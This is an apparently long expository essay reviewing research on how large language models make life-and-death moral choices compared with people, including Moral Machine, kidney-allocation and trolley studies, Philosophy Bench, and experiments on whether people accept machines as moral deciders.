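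The missing experiment would connect a model's activations to its stated reasons. A tester could take a dilemma in which the model cites someone's suffering as decisive, remove the care direction from its activations, and ask again. If the choice and the reason both changed, that would be good evidence that the reason had helped produce the choice. If the choice changed but the model still cited suffering, its justification would not reflect what produced the choice. If only the reason changed, the appeal to suffering probably never affected the choice.

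### Representing an emotion and having one

The component for emotional distress that researchers found responds to passages about distress. This doesn't establish that the model has anything like feelings. A system that predicts text needs to keep track of characters' emotions, since a grieving character says different words from a cheerful one, and it could do so for every character in a novel without feeling any of those emotions itself.

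An intervention could show more than this. Patients with ventromedial damage were unusually willing to endorse smothering a baby to save a group. If suppressing the distress component made a model endorse such acts more often, without changing its knowledge of the rules or its answers to easy cases, the component would be playing part of the role that emotion plays in people. That would matter a good deal on the functional criterion of moral reasoning, and it would give affective judgement in a machine a definite meaning.

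The experiment would not show that the model felt anything. Véliz could accept the result and reply that a moral zombie might have the same component. Someone who thinks feeling is nothing more than the right kind of internal organisation would give the result more weight, but the experiment could not settle which of them is right.

### What standard is fair?

People would also fail some of these tests if Haidt is right that they mostly reach a verdict first and find reasons for it afterwards. Even in the human data that Nunes and colleagues used for comparison, abstract values explained at most 38% of the variation in concrete judgements. It would therefore be unfair to deny that a model reasons just because it sometimes misreports why it chose something.

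It is fairer to require that a model's stated reasons predict how its choice changes when the facts change. If the hospital's model chooses the younger patient and the stated reason is her better chance of survival, then giving the older patient the better chance should reverse the choice, and swapping only their ages should not. Kant's shopkeeper, who is honest because it is good for business, would fail the same kind of test once honesty became unprofitable.

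Researchers should put the same altered cases to people, which most of these studies did not do. But matching people need not be enough for a model to pass. Researchers can test a model on the same decision a thousand times, with one detail changed and no memory of the last attempt, which is impossible with a doctor. A model's unnoticed bias towards donors could also affect decisions at every hospital that uses it, whereas one doctor's bias affects only that doctor's decisions.

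## Comparing machine and human choices about who lives and who dies

Researchers can compare a model's choices with people's without knowing how either made them. The comparison matters for trust because many people expect a machine to be utilitarian. Experiments have partly answered whether machines actually choose that way.

### Measuring a preference from many choices

One dilemma reveals little about a model's preferences. If the model saves a young woman and lets an old man die, it may have responded to age, sex or the order of the two descriptions. Researchers therefore give it hundreds or thousands of paired cases, vary the attributes at random and estimate each attribute's influence separately. The usual measure is the average marginal component effect (AMCE), the change in the chance of being saved when one attribute changes, averaged over everything else that varies.

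As an invented example, suppose a model chooses between two kidney patients 100 times. In every pair, one patient has dependents and the other has none, while their ages, health and other attributes vary at random. The model picks the patient with dependents in 78 pairs and the one without in 22, so

AMCE = 0.78 − 0.22 = 0.56.

The scale runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means the attribute makes no difference on average. Adding 1 to an effect and dividing by 2 converts it back into a share of choices, which is again 0.78 here.

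Different ways of choosing can produce the same average. The model in the example might favour patients with dependents by the same amount in every pair. Or it might always choose the patient with dependents in 56 of the pairs, perhaps those where both patients are under 60, and choose at random in the other 44. It would then pick the patient with dependents in about half of those 44, so the total would again be about 78.

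### The human baseline

The usual human baseline is the Moral Machine experiment, which Edmond Awad and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2018. Visitors to a website saw a self-driving car that could not avoid an accident and decided whom it should spare. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) reports that the experiment collected 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories, though most participants came from Western countries. The cases varied in nine ways, including the number, age, sex, fitness and social status of those at risk, whether they were humans or pets, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally.

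People most strongly preferred to save humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones. Both effects were about 0.6, so people chose the larger group about 80% of the time. They also favoured the young over the old (0.5), people crossing legally over those crossing illegally (0.3 to 0.4), high-status people over low-status people (0.3) and the fit over the unfit (0.2).

Some of these preferences conflict with official guidance, such as Germany's ethics code for automated driving, which calls for equal treatment regardless of personal characteristics. A model that ignored social status would follow the code more closely, even though it would match fewer of the participants' choices.

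### Stronger preferences than people's

*Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2024) compared machines with this baseline by putting between 5,000 and 50,000 such scenarios to each of 52 LLMs. Many models' choices favoured the same groups as people's did, but much more strongly.

| Who is favoured | People | GPT-4 | Most GPT-4o and o1 models |
|---|---|---|---|
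| Humans over pets | 0.6 | above 0.9 | 0.9 |
| The larger group over the smaller | 0.6 to 0.7 | above 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Those crossing legally over those crossing illegally | 0.3 to 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.1 | 0.5 | above 0.5 |
| Women over men | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| The fit over the unfit | 0.2 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

People abandoned the larger group in about one case in five and GPT-4 did so in fewer than one in twenty, so the difference between 0.6 and 0.9 is larger than it may look. The contrast is clearer in choices between pedestrians and passengers, where people were almost evenly divided and GPT-4 saved the pedestrians about three times in four.

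Part of this contrast comes from comparing one model with a crowd. A human effect of 0.6 could arise if 60% of people always saved the larger group and the other 40% ignored group size. Everyone in that 60% would then be more extreme than GPT-4. The result therefore shows that people disagree with one another while a single model's answers are mostly consistent, not that a typical person has moderate preferences. This difference matters if one model replaces many people.

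Some smaller models also reversed a human preference instead of exaggerating it. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, favoured the smaller group, with an effect of −0.3. Claude 3 Opus and two related models favoured people of low status (−0.3) and the unfit (about −0.5). Bin Ahmad and Takemoto suggest that these models may have learned principles from their training text about protecting the vulnerable and then applied them too rigidly.

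They summarised each model's overall difference from people as a distance,

D = √Σᵢ(mᵢ − hᵢ)²,

where mᵢ and hᵢ are the model's and people's effects for attribute i. GPT-4 came closest, at 0.6 to 0.8, most GPT-4o and o1 models were at 0.9 to 1.0, Claude 3 Opus was at 1.2, and two small Gemma 2 models were at about 2.0. A useful comparison is a machine that chooses at random, which would have an effect of 0 on every attribute. The rounded human figures put it at about 1.1 to 1.2. Claude 3 Opus was thus about as far from people as a coin would be, although it had definite preferences and the coin has none.

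A change of version could also reverse a model's choices. Earlier versions of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash saved the passengers about 85% of the time (−0.7), while the next version saved the pedestrians about as often (0.7). Someone who had approved the earlier versions because of their choices would have had no grounds for approving the next one.

### Do larger and newer models choose more like people?

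All 52 models date from 2023 or 2024, and their developers have since replaced them. A January 2026 study by Takemoto used the same test on 75 model configurations with between 0.27 billion and one trillion parameters. About 95% of them came out in 2024 or 2025, and some reason at length before answering. The study does not cover models released since then.

Larger models were closer to people. Takemoto found that distance fell with size S roughly as

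D ∝ S^−0.10.

A model ten times larger would therefore be about 21% closer to people (10^−0.10 ≈ 0.79). On the fitted line, a model with one billion parameters is at a distance of about 1.4, further from people than a random chooser, and a model with one trillion is at about 0.7. Size explained about half of the variation between models. Models that reasoned at length were also closer to people, but mainly when they were small. By the fitted equation, they are about 30% closer at one billion parameters and no closer at one trillion. Release date made no detectable difference after controlling for size, although two years is a short period for finding a trend.

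Takemoto describes this as evidence that moral judgement itself improves with scale, but the measure cannot support that claim. A model that starts to favour executives over homeless people gets closer to the human average, and it is hard to see why its moral judgement would have improved. The sizes of the commercial models are also only estimates, since their developers do not publish them, and large models differ from small ones in more than size. The safer conclusion is that larger models reproduce this pattern of human preferences more closely, though still imperfectly.

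### Who gets the kidney

The Moral Machine's car accidents are far-fetched, but the shortage of organs in hospitals is real. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) compared nine LLMs with people who had made the same choices in earlier studies. The researchers presented the work in June 2026 at FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all now old. The researchers told each model that the patient who did not get the kidney would probably die within a year.

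The first experiment used 14 pairs of patients who differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependents. The models mostly agreed with the human majority in preferring younger patients and lighter drinkers, but disagreed with it, and with one another, about dependents. Individual models also gave much more uniform answers than people did. About 17% of human choices went against the majority's preferred patient, while the eight models with reported figures departed from their own usual choice in 0.2% to 6.2% of answers.

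Dickerson and colleagues report that Claude 3.5 Haiku, unlike people, preferred patients with fewer dependents. This may partly reflect a tendency to choose whichever patient came first. In all three pairs that differed only in dependents, the patient with more of them came second. When the researchers swapped the order of the patients, Claude changed its preference in 36% of the 14 pairs, while Gemini 2.5 Pro never changed its preference.

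A second experiment examined how the models combined several attributes. The researchers described eight kinds of patient, who were 30 or 70, drank rarely or heavily, and were healthy or had skin cancer in remission. They put all 28 pairs to each model 30 times and compared the results with the choices of 289 people. The models and the people agreed on the best two and worst two candidates, so the differences appeared in the middle of the ranking.

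People generally gave age more weight than drinking, but they made exceptions. They might choose a healthy 70-year-old who rarely drank over a 30-year-old who drank heavily and had had cancer. The two DeepSeek models consistently favoured the 30-year-old, whatever the patients' other traits, while Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B always favoured the lighter drinker. Economists call such an ordering lexicographic. It works like alphabetical order, where the second letter counts only if the first letters are the same. This rules out trade-offs, so for a model that puts age first, no improvement in health could make up for being older.

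Not every model was this rigid, and two of the Gemini models ranked the patients in the same order as people did. It was also unclear how stable the models' priorities were. In the main experiment, each model's earlier answers stayed in the conversation, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku put drinking before age. When the researchers asked about each pair in a fresh conversation, both models put age first. A ranking that can change with earlier answers is a poor basis for allocating kidneys, even if each version is defensible on its own.

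The third experiment separated easy cases from controversial ones. When one patient was better placed in every respect, more than 90% of people typically chose that patient, and so did the models. In cases that divided people, most models often made the minority choice. They gave more weight than people did to the years of life a transplant would add and the hours the patient could work afterwards, and less to time on the waiting list and obesity. In the models' choices, a patient's children or sobriety also tended not to make up for a record of serious crimes. Testing only easy cases would therefore have made the models' choices look much more like people's than they were.

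### Is indecision a moral merit?

Dickerson and colleagues also offered a third option, flipping a coin. People chose it fairly often, but the models almost never did. Among the models, Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it most, but still much less than people did. When the researchers replaced the coin flip with other ways of not choosing, such as saying that both patients deserved the kidney or that more information was needed, the models still rarely used them.

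Refusing to choose can be a considered judgement. If two patients have equally strong claims, there is no reason to favour either, and flipping a coin gives them an equal chance. Dickerson and colleagues argue that hesitation can reveal an unresolved conflict and the need for more deliberation, and that a model which always chooses one patient gives a false impression of certainty. A doctor who saw only the model's answer would not know that thoughtful people disagreed about the case.

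Hesitation can also be a way of avoiding responsibility. *Who gets the kidney?* (Fetzer, 2026), Penn State University's account of the study, quotes Hosseini's suggestion that people may express indecision "because they don't want to accept agency". A surgeon who tossed a coin between a patient likely to live for thirty years and one likely to live for two could be accused of cowardice, because the surgeon would still have chosen to let the coin determine who died.

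People's coin flips were spread fairly evenly over the 14 cases, which helps to distinguish these explanations. If people flipped a coin only when the claims were closely balanced, the flips should have been concentrated in the hardest cases. The even spread fits people who dislike making such decisions at all, but it also fits people who believe that neither age nor drinking should affect anyone's claim to a kidney, since they would have a principled reason to flip every time. Researchers could separate the two groups by adding an option to let somebody else decide. People avoiding responsibility should often choose that option, while those who believe in equal chances should keep flipping the coin.

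Neither explanation makes the models' decisiveness a virtue. A person who makes a hard choice has to live with it and may have to justify it to the family. A model has to do neither, so its decisiveness is not courage. The decisiveness score that Libert and colleagues proposed would still reward it.

Training can make models less decisive, but it is harder to make them indecisive in the same cases as people. Dickerson and colleagues fine-tuned four open models on 3,960 decisions from 132 people. When a coin flip was among the options, fine-tuning raised the share of decisions that the best model, Qwen 3 14B, predicted correctly from 45% to 66%. However, in more than 60% of the cases where the tuned models chose a coin flip, the person had made a choice, and the models missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped a coin. Some of this failure was probably unavoidable, because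 people hesitate over different things and the models had no information about whose decision they were predicting. Two simple statistical models trained on the same decisions did about as well overall, predicting 64% and 67% correctly.

### Are machines utilitarian?

GPT-4's near-certain choice of the larger group is weak evidence that machines are utilitarian, because someone who believes in duties can also save five people instead of one when no duty stands in the way. In the Moral Machine, the car will hit one group or the other, and nobody has to use a person as a means. Although bin Ahmad and Takemoto conclude that LLMs have a strong utilitarian bias, the GPT-4o and o1 results fit that description especially badly. Most of those models gave more weight to whether pedestrians were crossing legally (0.8) than to how many people would survive (0.7). A utilitarian would need some further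 reason, such as deterring people from crossing illegally, to care about the law that much.

A better test uses cases in which the best outcome requires doing something wrong. In *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* (January 2026), Barabadi, Fotuhabadi and colleagues gave ChatGPT 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 12 scenarios that Iranian bilinguals had answered in earlier studies. Both models refused to push a stranger off a footbridge, while 37% of people who answered in Persian and 50% of those who answered in Arabic were willing to. In a version that also offered a switch, both models chose the switch. On this evidence, the models were less utilitarian than many people about direct physical harm.

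The results of the medical cases were more mixed. Both models agreed to take the decision-maker's own son off a ventilator to save five other patients, as did just over half of the people. In another scenario, both models rated an indirect way of saving five patients at a young man's expense above taking him off the ventilator. They gave very low ratings to using a comatose patient's organs to save five others, though 18% of people considered this very moral. In another case, moving the son to a better hospital could save him but would risk infecting nurses, who would survive. ChatGPT and most people approved of the move, but Claude refused because of the risk to public health. When the infection could kill the nurses, both models refused, but 47% of people would still have moved their son. Parental loyalty explains their choice more easily than either ethical theory does.

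Three of the other scenarios are poor tests of utilitarianism. They involve keeping the money in a lost wallet, lying on a CV and meeting a judge socially to win a case. Both models answered no in all three, which Barabadi and colleagues count as deontological. But a person who keeps a stranger's money to pay their own bills is being selfish, and a utilitarian would usually tell them to return it. Kahane and Shackel made the same criticism of the dilemmas that psychologists gave to brain-damaged patients.

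The study also appears to have recorded only one answer from each model to each question, so it cannot show how often either model would answer differently. When a model declined to answer because it had no moral preferences, the researchers asked it again to pick an option. They also tested newer versions, and ChatGPT 5 matched the earlier version's answers 82.4% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 70.6% of the time. The evidence is therefore stronger for the claim that LLMs respond to context than for any particular verdict.

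Benedict Brady's Philosophy Bench, the 2026 set of 100 ethically doubtful requests, covers more recent models and shows wide differences between model families. The Decoder reports that Claude models from version 4.5 onwards were the most deontological, and that they differed most from other models in their refusal to be dishonest. Grok 4.2 was the most consequentialist. Gemini 3.1 Pro shifted most when instructed to adopt either outlook. OpenAI's GPT-5 models mostly avoided moral language and followed the user's preferences.

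Brady's *Philosophy Bench* scores an answer −1 if it is deontological, +1 if it is consequentialist and 0 if it is a compromise, and marks refusals and evasions separately. To stop a model from looking principled merely by avoiding hard cases, the benchmark multiplies the model's average score by the share of cases it engages with. A model that averaged −0.6 but evaded a quarter of the cases would get −0.6 × 0.75 = −0.45.

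Even with this adjustment, obedience can look like concern for outcomes. In one scenario, a doctor wants to bypass the rules to enrol a child in a cancer study. A model might help because it has concluded that the child would benefit, or because it does whatever the user asks. Grok carried out such requests with little moral reflection, so the second explanation seems at least as likely. Another limitation is that the three LLMs that decided the scores by majority vote all came from families under test. Model families differ too much for any statement about what "AI" would choose to be reliable, but Philosophy Bench mostly concerns everyday requests and cannot show whom each model would save.

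### From hypothetical choices to working systems

In all these studies, the researchers supplied the facts. A real self-driving car has uncertain sensor readings and a fraction of a second in which to brake or steer, rather than a description of two groups with their ages and social status. Bin Ahmad and Takemoto acknowledge that the larger models, which agreed best with people, are too slow for that. Real kidney allocation depends on medical compatibility, transport and regulations, which Dickerson and colleagues deliberately left out to isolate the value judgements. A model that weighs age and drinking exactly as people do could still be dangerous if it misreads a blood test.

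The forced choice is artificial too. An LLM in a hospital might decline to choose, ask for the patient's records or refer the case to a committee, and its developer's instructions might require it to do so. An experiment that requires an answer measures what the model would do without those options. People's answers have a similar weakness. Moral Machine participants judged hypothetical accidents, so the human baseline may be a poor guide to what people would do in real ones.

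It would be more informative to test the exact version a hospital uses, with its real instructions and records of past patients. The tester could change one attribute in each record, such as the number of dependents, and calculate its average effect on the recommendation. The tester would also need to vary order, wording and earlier answers in the conversation, because each has changed some model's choices. The hospital would have to repeat the test after every update, since Gemini 1.5 Flash switched from favouring passengers to favouring pedestrians between one version and the next.

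## Measuring whether people accept a machine as the one who decides

Families may not want a model to choose between patients even if the hospital knows exactly how it chooses. Psychologists measure this objection by keeping the decision and its outcome the same and changing only who decides. They might randomly assign one group of participants to read that a doctor decided to operate on a child, who then died, and another to read the same story about a computer. Each participant sees only one version, so nobody is comparing people with machines. If the groups' average ratings differ by more than chance would explain, the change of decider caused the difference.

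### Driving, parole, surgery and drone strikes

*People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) reports a series of such experiments, run online with people in the United States and Canada. In Study 1, participants read that driving sometimes involves life-and-death decisions, and that in a new car model either a human driver or an autonomous computer program would make them. They then rated three statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree): that it was appropriate for this decider to make the decisions, that it should be the one to make them, and that it should be forbidden from doing so. The permissibility rating is the average of the three answers, with the last one reversed. Someone who answered 2, 3 and 4 about the program would score (2 + 3 + 2)/3, or about 2.3.

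The program's average rating was 2.80 and the human driver's was 4.33, a large gap compared with the variation among participants. If the ratings followed a bell curve, there would be about an 87% chance that a randomly chosen person who had read about the driver would give a higher rating than one who had read about the program.

In Study 2, the parole decision-maker was either CompNet, a supercomputer that government agencies use for calculations and decisions, or a committee of legal experts, mental health experts and community representatives. This comparison was less even, because the committee had relevant expertise and CompNet's was unclear. The description also mentioned victims' emotional testimony, which may have led participants to think a computer would miss something.

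Participants in these two studies might have objected because they expected a machine to decide badly. In Studies 3 to 6, participants therefore learned what the decider chose and what happened. In the surgery story, a car has hit a boy called Jason, who will probably be paralysed. An operation could repair his spine but has a 5% chance of killing him, and nobody can reach his parents. Either Dr Jones or a computer system called HealthComp decides to operate. In the military story, either Colonel Jones or CompNet fires a missile at a suspected terrorist in a crowded suburb. The strike either succeeds, killing him and slightly injuring a few bystanders, or fails, missing him and killing four children on their way to school.

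| Study | Decision | Outcome | Machine | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Driving | Not stated | 2.80 | 4.33 |
| 2 | Parole | Not stated | 1.80 | 3.42 |
| 3 | Surgery | Jason dies | 1.91 | 2.81 |
| 4 | Drone strike | Four children die | 1.69 | 2.97 |
| 5 | Drone strike | Good for half the participants, bad for the rest | 1.90 | 3.53 |
| 6 | Surgery | Jason recovers | 2.71 | 3.43 |

Good outcomes raised the ratings of both deciders but did not close the gap between them. In Study 5, the gap did not differ significantly between successful and failed strikes. HealthComp scored 2.71 when it saved Jason, slightly below Dr Jones's 2.81 when Jason died, although those ratings come from separate studies with slightly different descriptions.

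The effect of outcomes also shows a weakness in the measure. Neither decider could know how the operation would go, so the decision was equally reasonable whether Jason lived or died. Permissibility ratings therefore reflect some hindsight as well as people's views about who should decide. Bigman and Gray also did not test decisions without moral content, and they acknowledge that people might object to machines making those too.

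### Dividing the gap between thinking and feeling

Bigman and Gray suspected that people object to machines making decisions because they think machines lack a full mind. In Study 2, participants rated how well the decision-maker could think and plan (perceived agency) and how much it could feel (perceived experience). The committee scored 3.88 for agency and 3.70 for experience, while CompNet scored 2.73 and 1.20.

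To find out how much these perceptions explained, Bigman and Gray used mediation analysis, a statistical division of an effect into the part that runs through a measured variable and the part that does not. They coded the machine as 1 and the committee as −1. Because the codes are two units apart, the total effect of −0.80 is about half the gap in permissibility. It divides as follows:

−0.80 (total) = −0.39 (through agency) − 0.09 (through experience) − 0.32 (direct).

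Each indirect effect is how much the decider changes a perception, multiplied by how much permissibility rises with that perception when everything else in the analysis stays the same. The second factor is about 0.68 for agency (−0.57 × 0.68 ≈ −0.39) and 0.07 for experience (−1.25 × 0.07 ≈ −0.09). On these figures, participants saw a much bigger difference in feeling (experience) than in thinking (agency), but the difference in feeling was only weakly related to whom they would accept. Perceived agency accounts for about 49% of the total effect and perceived experience for about 11%.

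However, the paper may have swapped the labels on the two indirect effects. The standard error, which measures how much an estimate would vary from sample to sample, is 0.13 for agency and 0.04 for experience. In every mediation in Studies 3 to 6, experience has the larger error. The sample size and the spread of the ratings in Study 2 also imply errors of roughly 0.04 for agency and 0.12 for experience, which are close to the printed values with the labels swapped. If the labels are swapped, experience accounts for about half of the effect and agency for 11%. The total and direct effects would be the same either way.

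The table gives the figures as published. The total for the repeat of Study 4 is half the gap between its average ratings.

| Study | Total | Through agency | Through experience | Direct | Did the story say the machine lacked compassion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, parole | −0.80 | −0.39 | −0.09 | −0.32 | No |
| 3, failed surgery | −0.45 | −0.23 | −0.37 | 0.16 | Yes |
| 4, failed strike | −0.64 | −0.10 | −0.43 | −0.11 | Yes |
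| 4, repeated | −0.56 | −0.21 | −0.27 | −0.08 | No |
| 5, both kinds of strike | −0.81 | −0.25 | −0.38 | −0.19 | Yes |
| 6, successful surgery | −0.36 | −0.33 | −0.18 (not significant) | 0.15 | No |

The share of the gap that runs through experience ranges from 11% in Study 2, as printed, to 82% in Study 3. In Study 3, the shares for agency and experience add up to more than 100% because the direct effect is positive, meaning that the two perceptions predict a larger gap than Bigman and Gray found. Wording may explain some of the variation. Studies 3 to 5 described the machine as "totally lacking in emotional compassion" and the human as having plenty. When Bigman and Gray repeated Study 4 without these descriptions, the share through experience fell from 67% to 48% and the share through agency rose from 16% to 38%. Participants still found it less permissible for CompNet to decide (1.65)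 than for Colonel Jones (2.77).

In Study 6, the estimate for experience was −0.18 (95% confidence interval −0.47 to 0.12), which is too imprecise to show whether experience mattered. Almost everyone rated the machine's feelings near the bottom of the scale and the doctor's near the top, so the analysis could hardly separate the effect of lacking feelings from the effect of being a machine. Agency had a significant indirect effect every time. The results therefore only partly support the popular explanation that people object because machines cannot feel, since doubts about whether machines can think also seem to matter.

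### Why mediation does not prove cause

Bigman and Gray randomly assigned the decider, so the decider caused the gap in permissibility, but they did not randomly assign what participants thought of its mind. People who see more agency in a machine may also consider it more competent or know more about computers, and either could be why they accept it.

People's approval of the decider could also affect how much mind they attribute to it. A participant who dislikes the idea of a computer deciding might justify that reaction by scoring it low on thinking, much as Haidt's participants found reasons for verdicts they had already reached. Study 5 gives some evidence of this. Participants attributed more mind to the decider when the strike succeeded (2.89) than when it failed (2.56), although success depended on where the missile landed. Approval may therefore have raised their ratings of its mind.

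An experiment can avoid these problems by changing the perception itself. In Study 8, all 240 participants read that HealthComp would decide about Jason's surgery, then listened to a recording of it. Half heard it say in a flat voice that it had no emotions, and the rest heard it say in an expressive voice that it could feel. The expressive version raised perceived experience from 1.14 to 1.95. Permissibility rose only from 2.29 to 2.43, which was not statistically significant.

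This is weaker evidence against the importance of feeling than it may appear. A score of 1.95 is still far below Dr Jones's score of about 4 in the surgery studies. The mediation in Study 3 implies that permissibility rises by about 0.26 for each point of perceived experience, so an increase of 0.81 should raise it by about 0.21. The observed increase was 0.14, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.14 to 0.42, so Study 8 could not distinguish an effect of the predicted size from no effect. The expressive recording also affected perceived agency, so it did not test feeling alone.

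Bigman and Gray offer another explanation, based on a mediation analysis. The expressive version increased permissibility through perceived agency (0.16) and perceived experience (0.12), but it also had a negative direct effect (−0.21) that offset most of these gains. They suggest that the negative effect may come from the uncanny valley, the unease people feel about machines that seem almost human. Participants might instead have found it dishonest or manipulative for a computer to claim feelings. The difference matters in practice because a more convincing voice might reduce unease but would make a false claim more deceptive. Researchers could test both explanations by asking participants how uneasy they felt and how much they believed the machine.

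Other evidence on human-like machines is mixed. *Innocence over utilitarianism* (Sundvall, Drosinou and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which people judged trolley decisions as less moral when a robot with a human-like face made them than when a human or a robot without such a face did. This fits the uncanniness explanation. But the paper also cites research in which people judged humanoid robots more as they judge humans.

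The capacity to feel has a clearer causal effect on acceptance when the decider is human. Bigman and Gray gave 485 people a drone story that described Colonel Jones as having high or low agency (the capacity to think) and high or low experience (the capacity to feel). High experience raised the rated permissibility of his making the decision from 2.76 to 3.24, and high agency raised it from 2.71 to 3.27. People therefore seem to want a decider who can both think and feel. The result may not carry over to machines, because most people expect a computer to lack feelings, whereas an officer who lacks them sounds abnormal, perhaps even psychopathic.

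*Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022) also manipulated how much agency and experience people perceived in a machine, and found that this could bring their judgements of the machine closer to their judgements of humans. This supports the view that perceiving a mind in a machine changes how people judge it, but the study was about how people judge machines in general, not whether a machine should be allowed to decide.

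### Blame for acting and for doing nothing

People can object to a machine making a decision without blaming it more than they would blame a human for the same decision. In *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* (2016), Malle and Scheutz studied blame with a trolley case set in a coal mine. A train carrying four miners has lost its brakes and will hit a wall, killing them. A repairman, a repair robot or an AI system can switch the train to a side rail, where it will kill one other miner instead. Participants read whether the decider switched the train and then rated how much blame the decider deserved.

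Malle and his collaborators first reported in 2015 that people blamed a human more for switching the train than for leaving it on course, but blamed a robot more for leaving it on course. In the 2016 experiments, this asymmetry appeared when a drawing showed a mechanical-looking robot but not when it showed a humanoid one. Malle and Scheutz also report that the asymmetry can disappear when the story emphasises the victims, for example by saying the robot will "direct the train toward the single miner".

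The asymmetry suggests that people expect a machine to be utilitarian and blame it when it is not. But the size and exact form of the effect are less clear. According to Sundvall and colleagues, participants in the 2015 study blamed the robot about equally for either choice, and the stronger evidence of a reversal came from ratings of how wrong each choice was.

The effect has also appeared outside the United States, though not everywhere. *Blaming the Reluctant Robot* (Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz, 2021) compared American and Japanese participants. Sundvall and colleagues report that both groups judged a robot more harshly than a human for failing to intervene. At least for blame, this result does not support Bigman and Gray's speculation that Japanese people might accept machine decisions more readily because they were more familiar with robots.

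Zhang and her colleagues found a different pattern in China (*Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas*, 2023). According to Hedrih's *New scientific findings highlight the complexity of moral judgments of AI agents* (2023), 195 undergraduates judged the switch version of the trolley problem and 194 judged the footbridge version. In the switch version, students considered the AI less moral and more blameworthy than the human whether or not it diverted the trolley. In the footbridge version, they condemned pushing the stranger more than doing nothing, and judged the human and the AI alike. People who simply wanted machines to save the most lives would have been more willing to let an AI push than a human.

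Trolley cases also make it hard to tell what people want from a machine, because the utilitarian option requires action and the deontological one does not. People may blame a robot for inaction because doing nothing looks like a malfunction, whereas they can imagine a person freezing in horror. Sundvall and colleagues avoided this problem with a story in which a lifeguard must act either way. Two drunk motorboaters crash into a fisherman's boat, and there is time to save either the fisherman or the motorboaters. Across eight experiments with 3,752 participants, people judged a robot more favourably for saving the innocent fisherman than for saving the two motorboaters. When everyone in the water was equally innocent or equally at fault, they judged it more favourably for saving the two. Judgements of robots and humans differed most when the lifeguard violated the relevant norm. This suggests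 that people hold robots more strictly to whichever norm stands out, whether that is saving more lives or protecting the innocent.

Two studies suggest that people do not always blame machines more than humans. In *Guilty Artificial Minds* (2021), participants blamed a robot somewhat less than a human in three of four conditions. In *Who's to Blame?* (2025), Meier, Wylie and Laham found that people blamed whichever party had violated a norm, human or machine, and that blaming one party more reduced the blame for the other.

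*Moral Uncanny Valley revisited* (2023) concludes from this kind of evidence that people object to particular machine decisions, not to machine decisions in general. For example, people judge a robot nurse more harshly than a human nurse for medicating a patient by force, but accept either one disobeying an order that would violate the patient's autonomy. These results rule out the idea that people rate every machine decision lower by the same amount. But they do not refute Bigman and Gray's finding, because someone might approve of what the robot nurse did and still think a person should have made the decision.

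*Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* (2024) asked people in the United States, Japan and Germany about an action by a human or robot pilot. Respondents judged the action about equally wrong in both cases but held the robot less responsible than the human, especially in Germany. A public survey that asked only whether the machine did anything wrong would miss this difference.

### Emotions about a car that chooses

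*Permissibility, Moral Emotions, and Perceived Moral Agency in Autonomous Driving Dilemmas* (Dong, You and Li, 2025) reports two more recent experiments, run in China with a similar permissibility scale. In both experiments, another vehicle hits a black car from behind, and either a human driver or an autonomous system has to choose where the car goes. Participants rated the decider before and after learning its choice, and reported how strongly they felt ten emotions, including anger, sympathy, gratitude and disgust.

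In the first experiment, which had 254 participants, a car could stay in its lane and kill two pedestrians or swerve and kill one. Averaged across both ratings, the human driver scored 4.02 for swerving and 3.03 for staying in the lane, while the AI scored 2.94 and 2.43. Participants preferred the choice that saved more lives, whoever made it, but they also preferred a human decider. Their emotions depended on both the choice and the decider, with no sign that the effect of the choice differed between the human and the AI.

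In the second experiment, with 269 participants, swerving would send the car over a cliff and kill the driver. This time, the combination of who decided and what they chose strongly affected participants' emotions. When the AI sacrificed the driver to save two pedestrians, participants felt more contempt, anger, disgust and fear, and less sympathy and guilt, than when the human driver made the same choice. When the car stayed in its lane and killed the pedestrians, participants felt less contempt and anger, and more gratitude, towards the AI than towards the human driver.

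In the first of these results, the human and the AI performed different acts, even though the physical outcomes were the same. The human driver could sacrifice himself by going over the cliff or save himself at the pedestrians' expense by staying in his lane. The AI could sacrifice or protect a person in its care. The result may therefore reflect this difference rather than revulsion at a machine that kills. People would probably also feel differently about a taxi driver who jumped clear and let the taxi take a passenger over the cliff. A fairer comparison would put a passenger in the car and have either a human or an AI at the controls who would survive in both cases.

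Acceptance can change substantially after the choice is made. Before it, participants gave the human driver an average rating of 4.00 and the AI 2.27. If the driver then saved himself, his average fell from 4.03 to 2.92, while the AI's rose from 2.24 to 2.77 for the same choice. The gap almost disappeared, mainly because the human lost support. People asked in the abstract whether they would let a machine decide may therefore answer differently than they would after an accident.

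In the second experiment, people who felt more disgust were more likely to lower their rating, and those who attributed more moral agency to the decider were less likely to. In the first, contempt and gratitude predicted changes in the expected directions. Dong and colleagues also report that staying in the lane made ratings less likely to fall. This is hard to reconcile with the average ratings after the choice, which were only 2.19 for staying and 3.53 for swerving, so they may have reversed a label in the analysis. Like the mediation results, these associations do not show that an emotion changed anyone's mind. They also concern what observers feel, not whether observers think the machine can feel.

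### What people who build the cars think

Engineers know that a self-driving car has no inner moral life, so its lack of emotion might not trouble them. Between March 2022 and July 2023, *‘That’s just weird’* (Milford, Elger and Shaw, 2025) interviewed 46 experts, 33 of whom had direct experience of developing autonomous vehicles. Most participants lived or worked in Europe or the United States.

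Sixteen experts said that the car does not decide at all, and that its choices come from its designers, its training data or other outside influences. Their view challenges the design of most acceptance experiments, which name either a human or a machine as the decider and leave out the people who built the machine. A participant who thinks of CompNet as a tool might rate it low because they believe a tool cannot properly hold authority, not because they believe its mind is defective. Researchers could test this by describing the same computer either as an independent decider or as carrying out a policy that a named group of people wrote.

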